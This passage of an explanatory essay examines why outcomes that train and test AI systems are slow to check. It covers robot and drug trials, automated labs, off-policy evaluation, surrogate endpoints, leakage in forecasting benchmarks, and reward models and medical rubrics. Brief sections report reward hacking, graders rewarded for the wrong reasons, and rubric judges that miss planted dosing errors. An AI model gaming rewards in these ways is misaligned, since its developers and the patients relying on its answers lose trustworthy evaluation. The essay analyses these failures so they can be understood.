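These examples differ enormously in how long an answer takes:

| Question | Observations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
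| Does this patch pass its tests? | One run | Seconds to minutes |
| Is a robot model that succeeds 12.8% of the time better than one at 7.2%? | About 900 attempts | About 17 hours on the RoboDojo bench |
| Does a letter raise responses from 5.0% to 5.5%? | About 62,000 people | Weeks, if posted all at once |
| Is a driverless car no deadlier than people? | 275 million miles without a death | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
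| Is it 20% less deadly? | 11 billion miles | About 500 years with 100 cars |

Tests still need supervision even when resets are faster. Chen and colleagues report that one model moved the arms so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene. In a simulator, the same movements would only have lowered its score.

Engineers also learn little about a new setting from a cheap trial. Understanding Robots recounts how the company Fauna Robotics had taught a robot to walk on almost every surface, but it had trouble with a high-friction, textured carpet. The engineers then bought a lot of carpets, but they could not have included that one in their tests before they knew it was a problem.

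### Does the outside world set the pace?

If experiments are this slow, a very capable AI system might think of a cure in an afternoon and still wait years to find out whether it works. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up this problem in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He listed five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The speed of the outside world: cells divide and patients recover at their own pace, and some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
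- The need for data: physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict.
- Constraints from people: laws, customs and reluctance to change can block a good idea.
- Physical laws: no amount of intelligence makes a signal travel faster than light.

Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argued that intelligence would gradually find ways around the obstacles, for example by designing better experiments. He also blamed much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. Raising the difference a trial must detect from half a percentage point to five points does cut the number of people needed in each group from 31,000 to about 430.

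The COVID-19 vaccines are his best example, although they also show a limit of the argument. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial began in July 2020 and produced a clear result by November, with 8 cases of COVID-19 among vaccinated volunteers and 162 in the placebo group. But a strong benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to find. The trial had about 22,000 people in each group, and the small risk of heart inflammation, mainly in young men, was discovered only after millions had received the vaccine.

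In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast much slower change, with AI transforming the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, people still have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that caution slows adoption further in safety-critical work. They cite a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

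Both sides accept that real-world testing is slow. They disagree partly about how far better ideas can make up for this, which depends on whether the aim is to finish one project sooner or to finish more projects a year. If a drug takes three years to design and seven to test, AI that designed it instantly would shorten the project only from ten years to seven. But AI that chose better candidates could greatly increase the number of drugs approved. Companies test about 13 drugs for each one approved at a success rate of 7.9%, but they would test only two or three at 40%, so the same money and number of volunteers would yield about five times as many approvals.

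Each of those drugs would still take seven years to test. Companies can test independent discoveries side by side, but if each discovery depends on the result of the last, a decade has room for only one full trial and part of another. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on either shorter trials or a lot of biology that can advance without waiting for them. Laboratory work on cells and molecules may well be able to advance this way. Treatments for ageing or for slow diseases such as Alzheimer's look much less promising, unless researchers find an early measurement they can trust in place of the final outcome.

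### Laboratories that run themselves

Many experiments happen in a dish or a furnace, where nobody gets hurt and researchers can start over with a fresh sample. The main demands are labour and the time between experiments, and robots can reduce both.

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its computer proposes a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray machine records a pattern from the product. Software uses the pattern to estimate what the product contains, and if there is too little of the target compound, the computer tries another recipe. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the laboratory made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, after trying 355 recipes.

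A group led by the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predicted compounds had different metals in a regular order within the crystal. The group's main objection was that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made known materials in which the metals were mixed at random over the same positions. The two kinds of crystal can give very similar X-ray patterns, and the software had identified the wrong one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended its syntheses but accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better.

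The robots did save labour by making and measuring samples day and night. The dispute is about whether the software identified those samples correctly. A laboratory that makes two or three candidate materials a day needs a reliable way to identify them, and a systematic mistake in the software will be repeated in every batch. Having an expert check the results would remove much of that risk, but it would bring back some of the labour the robots had saved.

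OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose an outcome that is much easier to measure. In work they published in February 2026, GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. Ginkgo's robots prepared the mixtures on plates with hundreds of wells and measured how much protein each mixture made. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. The companies reported a cost of $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous best of $698.

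This task comes close to a coding environment. Everyone agrees that more protein for less money is better, a number shows which mixture did best, the reactions take hours, and thousands can run in parallel from the same starting materials. But the result covers only one protein, which glows green and so is very easy to measure, and the companies acknowledged that they had yet to show that the recipe works for others. If the protein were a medicine, making it cheaply would also not show whether it helps patients.

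### Learning from use

Another approach is to let a product learn from the work it already does. Physical Intelligence tried this with robots in November 2025. Its model, π*0.6, first learned by imitating people, then practised tasks on real robots. Human supervisors took over when it made mistakes and recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

A success or failure at the end doesn't show which of several hundred movements caused it. The company therefore trained a second network to estimate, at each moment, how far the robot was from finishing. For example, a robot making coffee might pick up the filter handle at a bad angle and fail to fit it into the machine ten seconds later. The estimated distance from finishing should increase when the robot grips the handle, so training can discourage the bad grip as well as the failed fitting. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and the company says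 that on some of its hardest tasks the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

These are the company's own results on tasks its robots had practised. Understanding Robots warns that firms often tune robots for particular tasks, so good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on others, even closely related ones. With this method, people also still have to supervise the robots, correct them and judge the results.

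Software products have far more users than any company has robots. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In September 2025 the company said that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and explained how it trained the model on users' responses. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

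0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next step in under two hours. Its retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, so the gain was mostly in sparing people unwanted ones.

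At this scale noise hardly matters. Even if only one request in ten led to a suggestion, 62,000 responses, the number in the letter example, would arrive in just over two minutes. But a programmer can accept a suggestion that later turns out to contain a mistake, and the reward in this example doesn't reflect that.

The attempts lower different parts of the cost:

| Attempt | What it mainly lowers | What it leaves |
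|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY | Money per patient; limits on parallel recruitment | The time the disease takes |
| Waymo's paid service | Money; limits on parallel driving | Harm to the public; rarity of deaths; changing software |
| RoboDojo's test bench | Reset time; noise from uneven conditions | Few robots; human scoring |
| A-Lab | Labour; gaps between experiments | Mistakes in identifying the product |
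| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Labour; limits on parallel trials | Whether the recipe works for other proteins |
| π*0.6 | Unclear cause | Human supervision; few robots |
| Cursor Tab | Waiting; money; noise | Whether accepted code is good |

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI should learn this way far more widely, because imitating people can't take it much beyond what people already know. They want agents to act over months or years and learn from rewards measured in the world. A health assistant might use a person's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor might use exam results. The user's feedback would help decide which measurements count and how much.

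These rewards aren't limited to a human grader's opinion, but they don't make slow outcomes arrive sooner. An assistant can check a user's heart rate every minute, but a heart attack may be decades away, and improving heart rate may do nothing to prevent it. One person's record is also noisy. If a user sleeps better in the week after the assistant suggests less coffee, the cause might be the coffee, a quiet week at work or the weather. A company with a million users could give the advice to a random half and compare the two groups. It could also have a single user alternate weeks with and without coffee, but this method doesn't work for choices with lasting effects, such as surgery.

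Patel also thinks that deployment provides the most valuable information. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. Only deployment exposes a model to what happens inside an organisation and shows which mistakes it tends to make there. He compares today's systems to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but never an internship.

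Collecting this experience would not be enough, because current training methods need so much of it. Patel accepts an estimate that models in training get about a millionth as much out of each example as people do. Cursor can still use these methods because it receives hundreds of millions of requests a day. A company founder makes perhaps a few dozen decisions that matter, each in circumstances that will not recur, so Patel concludes that AI must learn to get much more from each one. Even with more efficient learning, it may still be unclear what caused an outcome. A lawyer could tell a model months later that she had followed its advice and lost the case, but nobody could tell it whether a different argument would have won.

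## Can past records or early signs replace waiting for the outcome?

Some outcomes have already happened and been recorded, so a developer can ask a model to predict an event from years ago and check the answer immediately. This has worked very well for some kinds of prediction. It is harder to use for testing plans, because a record covers only what people actually did.

### Answers that already existed

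Weather centres have spent decades assembling reanalyses, which are reconstructions of the past atmosphere that combine old measurements with a physical model. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast system on 39 years of them. In each training example, the system receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and six hours earlier, then predicts the state six hours later. A computer scores the prediction by comparing it with the record. At four examples a day, 39 years provide about 57,000 examples, each covering the whole planet. To forecast ten days ahead, the system feeds its own predictions back in, taking 40 steps. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that this takes less than a minute and that the results were significantly better than those of the most accurate conventional single-forecast systems on 90% of 1,380 measures.

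Biologists had built up a similar archive of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1971 researchers have deposited the shapes they find in the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the sequence of amino acids, and a computer measures how far the prediction is from the laboratory's result. The organisers of a 2020 contest tested systems on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, so no system could have trained on them. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8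 ångströms for the next best method.

Wei's remedy for slow checks was to do the work in advance, and thousands of scientists had already done this for protein shapes, for their own reasons. But their results can't be used to check whether a drug that attaches to one of those proteins will help a patient.

Both archives can also be used to score any prediction, because a prediction doesn't affect the outcome. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't change whether it rains. This isn't true of plans, which are meant to change what happens.

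### Replaying the past under a different rule

Sometimes a computer can calculate what a different plan would have led to. Google's data centres constantly assign computing jobs to machines, and each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, the idle processors go to waste. *AlphaEvolve* describes how the system of that name searched for a better way to choose machines. It wrote candidate rules as short programs, and a simulator replayed historical snapshots of jobs and machines under each one. The rule it found gives each machine a score:

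score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the same share for memory. The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. A second has 4 processors and 64 GB free, so m is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The rule selects the first machine, where the job would leave 2 processors and 8 GB free. On the second, it would leave 2 processors and 56 GB free, and much of that memory might be unusable.

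Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements there agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025). These are the company's own figures, but they include measurements from real use.

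The replay was a fair test because a job needs roughly the same capacity whichever machine runs it. A mistake would also have done limited harm, because the rule only ranked machines that the existing scheduler had already decided could run the job. Other parts of computing have the same advantages. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to remove from a computer's fast memory when it fills up, work that previously took people months. A log of past requests is enough, in principle, to test such a rule.

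### Actions that nobody took

Records of decisions about people rarely allow this kind of replay. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have. A doctor's notes show how a patient did on the chosen treatment, but not how the patient would have done on the one the doctor rejected.

Such records can still be useful if chance played a part in the decisions. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new policy, or rule for choosing actions, would do from decisions that people or machines made under an old one. The standard method, importance weighting, gives a case more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to choose the action in that case:

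estimated value = (1/n) × the sum over all n cases of (new probability ÷ old probability) × result

Suppose a clinic invites 1,000 patients to a check-up. For each patient, a computer chooses at random between a letter, with probability 99.9%, and a phone call, with probability 0.1%. It happens to choose 999 letters and one call. Of the patients who got letters, 50 book an appointment, and so does the one who got the call. The clinic wants to know how many patients would book if it phoned half of them. The weights are

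- each letter: 0.5 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.5
- the phone call: 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500

and the estimate is (50 × 0.5 + 1 × 500) ÷ 1,000 = 52.5%. If the patient who got the call had not booked, the estimate would have been 2.5%. If calls really persuade 10% of patients and letters 5%, the right answer is 7.5%, so both estimates are badly wrong.

The formula is unbiased, so if the clinic could repeat the exercise many times, the estimates would average 7.5%. But it has only one set of records, and one patient's decision moves the estimate by 50 percentage points. Had the clinic phoned 10% of patients at random, each call would have had a weight of 5, and the estimate would usually have come within about three percentage points of the right answer. An organisation can therefore make its future records much more useful by making a modest share of its decisions at random and recording the probabilities it used.

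Weighting also requires the old policy to have had some chance of choosing every action the new one might choose, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. And the records must include whatever influenced the old policy's choices. If staff had phoned the patients who seemed keenest, without recording how keen they seemed, calls would look more persuasive than they are.

Long tasks make the problem worse, because the ratios for successive actions multiply. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, a record of all ten gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The records of a long negotiation or court case are therefore a poor test of a very different strategy. Reinforcement learning for language models relies on the same ratio, which is partly why trainers limit how far one update can move a token's probability.

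### Early signs of a late result

When no record covers a new action, researchers may be able to try it and judge it by a surrogate outcome, an early sign they measure in place of the result they care about. For example, they might measure the size of a tumour instead of waiting for data on survival.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when early measurements can serve as a surrogate for the final outcome. Among people who started out alike and now have the same early measurements, those who received the treatment must have the same chances of each final outcome as those who did not. This means the whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the surrogate. Test scores could fail this condition as a surrogate for pupils' later earnings, because smaller school classes may raise earnings partly through social skills that the tests don't measure.

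Using several early measurements makes it more likely that they cover all the routes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them in three steps:

1. Find older records that contain both the early measurements and the final outcomes, and fit a formula that predicts the outcomes from the measurements.
2. Run the new experiment for long enough to collect the early measurements.
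3. Use the formula to predict each participant's final outcome, and compare the average for the treated group with the average for the control group.

Suppose the older records link each extra point in mathematics to a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading to a rise of 0.6. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points. This prediction also assumes that the scores mean the same thing for the children in the experiment as for those in the records.

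Athey and her co-authors tested the index on GAIN, a Californian job programme for people on welfare. In the late 1980s, a trial in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results, fitted the index to 13,725 people in three other parts of California, and tried to recover the nine-year effect from Riverside's early data:

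| Riverside data used | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 9 years | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Projecting the 18-month effect forward unchanged would have given nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's benefit faded. The index came close because the older records showed how early jobs and earnings related to employment over all nine years. Its estimates stayed between 5.8 and 6.5 points from 18 months onwards, so the match at 18 months doesn't look like luck.

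However, the researchers needed the nine-year results to tell that 18 months was enough and three months was not. They acknowledge that no one can check the assumptions using only early data from an experiment and older records that don't show who was treated. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results, which others could use for similar programmes. There is some evidence that an index can work for somewhat different programmes, since Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly while the other sites put more emphasis on training.

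An index can also stop predicting the outcome when people start trying to raise it, which is Goodhart's law again. Athey and colleagues give the example of using clicks to predict purchases. Clicks predict purchases when adverts are informative, but a clickbait advert can attract clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding another measurement, such as time spent on the website, makes the index harder to game, though not impossible.

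### The heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave some of these patients drugs that suppress the extra beats, hoping to prevent these deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them, one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and only these patients entered the main comparison between drug and placebo. Judged by this early sign, the treatment had already worked in all of them. But over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The organisers stopped that part of the trial. Journal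 Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Extra heartbeats predict sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them. The Prentice condition failed because the drugs also affected survival in some other way, so a patient with few extra beats while taking the drug was not as safe as a patient who had few without it.

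*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs had not revealed the danger either. One likely reason is that many people with heart disease die anyway, so without a similar untreated group nobody could tell which deaths the drugs had caused. A randomised comparison of about 1,500 patients made the difference in deaths obvious.

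### Practising on questions that events have settled

Forecasting is a good test of how far language models can learn from past outcomes. Websites such as Polymarket, where people bet on events, and Metaculus, where they submit predictions, have thousands of old questions with known answers.

In *Future-as-Label* (January 2026), a model makes four forecasts for each event, and the outcome determines their rewards. If the event happens, each forecast's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave, so a higher probability gets a higher reward. For example, forecasts of 90%, 70%, 50% and 20% would get −0.11, −0.36, −0.69 and −1.61, with a mean of −0.69. Training then reinforces the 90% forecast most strongly and discourages the 20% one.

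The 90% forecast may still have been overconfident. If such events happen only 70% of the time, a model that always answers 90% scores −0.76 on average, because the log score gives a large penalty each time the event doesn't happen. A model that answers 70% scores −0.61. Accurate probabilities therefore score better on average over many questions, but a bad forecast can score better than a good one on a single question.

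Developers also have to make sure that the model is predicting the answer and not finding it out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, list several ways in which information from the future can get into a test:

- The question gives away its own answer. Imagine that someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a developer used the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a developer who already had the answer could only have had a "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had problems of this kind.
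- Hindsight shapes the question. A model that wrote questions from old news reports asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand.
- Search results include later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.
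- The model knows more than its developer states. GPT-4o officially knew nothing after October 2023, but with a suitable prompt it gave the date of a presidential meeting in November. Paleka and colleagues add that it might have guessed the date from earlier news.
- The model copies people. If it can look up the betting odds, it can match the human crowd without any skill of its own.

They argue that nobody can trust the published scores until developers rule these leaks out, but they don't claim to have proved that any score would fall without them. Restricting the search to old pages isn't enough because the model may still have the answer stored in its weights, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. Even the developers may not know what a model has seen. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a small open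 model on about 54,000 past questions. When the researchers asked the model when its knowledge ended, it gave inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024.

Recent results are encouraging but modest. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions and let it search for evidence, with filters to keep out leaked answers. Its calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match how often events happen, improved by 30–40%, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions, its error score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken.

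That lead is too small to mean much. If leaked information gave a model the answers to two of the 265 questions, cutting its error on them from about 0.25 to zero, its average error would fall by about 0.002. The more useful finding is that the trained model performed about as well at roughly 5% of the running cost.

The surest protection is to use questions that nobody can answer yet. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), the developers took some training questions from betting markets and had a language model write others, due to be settled within three to seven days. They finished training by 25 August 2026 and tested the model only on markets that opened from 31 August. This prevents most leaks but brings back the wait, which is tolerable only because the questions are so short-term. Other forecasting work also has short horizons, such as *AlphaBet*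 (2026), where the median test question has a horizon of six days.

Longer forecasts are much harder to practise. To train on ten-year questions whose answers are now known, without leaks, a developer would need a model that knew nothing about the past ten years. Training on one question can also leak the answer to another. A model that has just learned who won an election has a strong hint about who won the earlier primary in the winner's party. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues note that the model then practises only short-range forecasts, because it has already learned what happened just before each question.

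A reliable forecaster could save a lot of testing by predicting which experiments are worth running. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training models to judge which of two research ideas will do better. Reinforcement learning alone consistently led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first had to train the model on written examples of good reasoning. Even a good forecaster learns from ideas that somebody chose to test. Similarly, a model trained to predict unemployment from past events hasn't necessarily learned what unemployment would have been if the government had cut taxes.

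### When the wait can be shortened

In every successful case, someone had already waited for the outcomes and recorded them. GraphCast used decades of weather measurements, and the surrogate index used nine years of employment records. A developer can train a predictor on such records straight away, provided that the prediction doesn't change the outcome. To test a new action, the developer needs either a reliable way to calculate its effects, as Google had for its data centres, or records in which chance led people to take that action fairly often. An early sign is safest to use when it has already matched the final result for several similar treatments.

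A treatment that works in a new way has no such history, and CAST shows why a plausible theory can't take its place. As a compromise, regulators in the United States can approve a drug for a serious disease on the basis of an early sign, while generally requiring the company to keep testing whether patients actually benefit. An AI developer could similarly train a health assistant on early signs and correct it as the final outcomes come in. Users would have the assistant years sooner, but the developer might not discover a fault like the one in the heart drugs until it had harmed some of them.

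## Can a model judge or a rubric replace the missing check?

A doctor can often tell that an answer to a patient's question is poor without waiting to see what happens to the patient. Where developers have no verifier, record or early sign, they can use judgments like this as the reward. A training run may produce a million answers, too many for people to read, so a model has to do the grading.

### Learning what people prefer

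The oldest such grader is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training gives every answer a score r, so that the scores predict which of two answers people will prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This formula, called Bradley–Terry, predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time if A scores 2 and B scores 1. The trained model can score new answers almost instantly, but it learns whatever influenced people's choices. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

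Another method compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a grader that reasons about the two answers and then outputs its confidence that the new one is better. Software converts this into a win rate, which becomes the reward. Because every attempt is compared with the same reference answer, attempts can earn different rewards even when the grader rates them all as worse than the reference.

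StepFun added several protections, each against a fault that had already been noticed. The grader lowers its confidence when an answer is too long, and answers with invented citations or overconfident claims earn no reward. While StepFun trained the grader, another model checked its reasoning and cut the grader's reward when it had picked the right answer for a bad reason. In a test of 200 training steps, this check improved results by 0.5–3% on every benchmark.

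### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Some methods use no separate grader, such as taking a majority vote among a model's own answers. Voting works only if software can tell when two answers match. Software can match two numbers, but two letters to a patient will almost never be identical.

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much training on each answer would change the model's parameters. A small change means the answer already fits the model well. The method ranks eight answers to each question and gives the highest reward to the one that would change the parameters least.

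Training Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems without showing it any answers raised its average mathematics score from 42.6% to 69.8%. Training with the true answers raised it to 67.1%. But Qwen models have also improved with random rewards, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on other models. The measure used in training also needs a correction for length. Without it, the answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed.

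Using a model's own confidence as the reward can't catch mistakes the model is confident about. For example, a model that is confidently wrong about a drug would tend to give its highest rewards to answers that repeat the error.

### Scoring one medical answer

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. Gunjal and her co-authors had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. In the simplest version of their method, a model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and software calculates

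score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong is the special case with one criterion.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Amounts are in milliequivalents (mEq), a unit for dissolved salts, and the base deficit measures how far the blood is from its normal acid-base balance.

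| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why doctors first correct only part of the deficit | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the working: 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | Yes | Yes |
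| Says what the base deficit indicates | 2 | No | Yes |
| Gives the full amount without warning of the risks | −1 | No | No |

In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI whose rubrics include negative weights, the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, which here is 22. By that rule, answer A scores 16 ÷ 22, or 73%, and answer B scores 100%.

A third answer could copy B and add that there is no need to measure the patient's potassium or look for the cause of the acidosis. It would also score 100%, because no criterion mentions either step. But bicarbonate moves potassium from the blood into cells, so if the patient's potassium is already low, following this advice could stop his heart.

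The question seems to contain a mistake. The usual formulas put the base deficit nearer 25 than 40 at the given pH and bicarbonate level. An answer that pointed this out would earn no points for it, and would lose points if it then used the lower figure.

### Do rubrics produce better models?

Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on 1,000 others. In the rubric versions shown here, the judge gave each answer a single score based on the whole rubric, which generally worked better than adding up the weights of individual criteria.

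| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric, which breaks the judgement into parts, added 8.1 points on its own. A reference answer, which gives the judge outside information, added 7.8 on its own, and the two together added 12. Training the model to imitate expert answers produced a score of only 20.4%.

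However, the final test also used rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both graded it and provided the rewards in training. A model that had learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would do well in both training and the final test. A science test was more independent because it used multiple-choice questions with fixed answers. On that test, the best rubric method beat plain marks by up to 7% in relative terms.

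The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a later study that extended the method by combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with verifiable rewards for closed ones. The study got better results with the combination than with either type of reward alone.

### How far judges agree with doctors

The evidence for HealthBench is mostly about agreement. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries produced more than 5,000 conversations and wrote a rubric for each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model judges the criteria one at a time.

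OpenAI also collected 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 answers to check the judge. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

Doctors don't agree perfectly with one another either. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of part of the benchmark, reports that two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On 52 cases from the original benchmark, physicians scored 0.728 against one another, and model graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians. Models are therefore not far behind doctors in deciding whether an answer meets a criterion, but this doesn't show that an answer that meets the criteria is safe.

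Farrow and his co-authors tested this by taking answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and having other models insert one clinical error into a copy of each. For example, one altered answer about a child's ear infection suggested aspirin for the pain, but aspirin can cause a rare but dangerous condition in children. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their judgements, they found that the error could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

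The most common result was a tie, with both versions getting the same rubric score. If a tie counts as half a win, the original beat the altered answer in 59.9% of HealthBench pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The reviewers all agreed that wrong doses could change a patient's care, yet these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. One answer containing a hundredfold overdose got a score indistinguishable from the safe version's.

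A better judge doesn't solve this problem if the rubric never mentions the altered fact. When the researchers regraded some of the pairs with two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result.

Checking each claim against search results worked better. In 380 pairs with tied scores, a model doing this caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also found unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody established how many of those were real mistakes.

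### A grader for written proofs

Mathematics provides the best evidence that a trained grader can work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) describes a system that writes and grades proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. The team took 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, and experts marked sample solutions 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader's reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the expert's, so it earned 0.5 for giving a 1 to a proof the expert had marked 0.5.

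A grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right mark, even if it invented the faults it claimed to have found. The researchers trained a second model to check whether those faults were real, and the average quality score of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. They then trained a prover against the grader and also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs honestly. As the proofs became harder to mark, repeated checks by the models replaced human marking, and in the last two rounds of training the labelling was fully automatic.

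The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Using a lot of computation per problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the system's own grader.

A written proof suits this method because everything needed to judge it is on the page, apart from standard results that a mathematician can look up. A careful enough reader can find any false step. But reading a treatment plan more carefully can't show how the patient will respond.

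### The reported universal verifier

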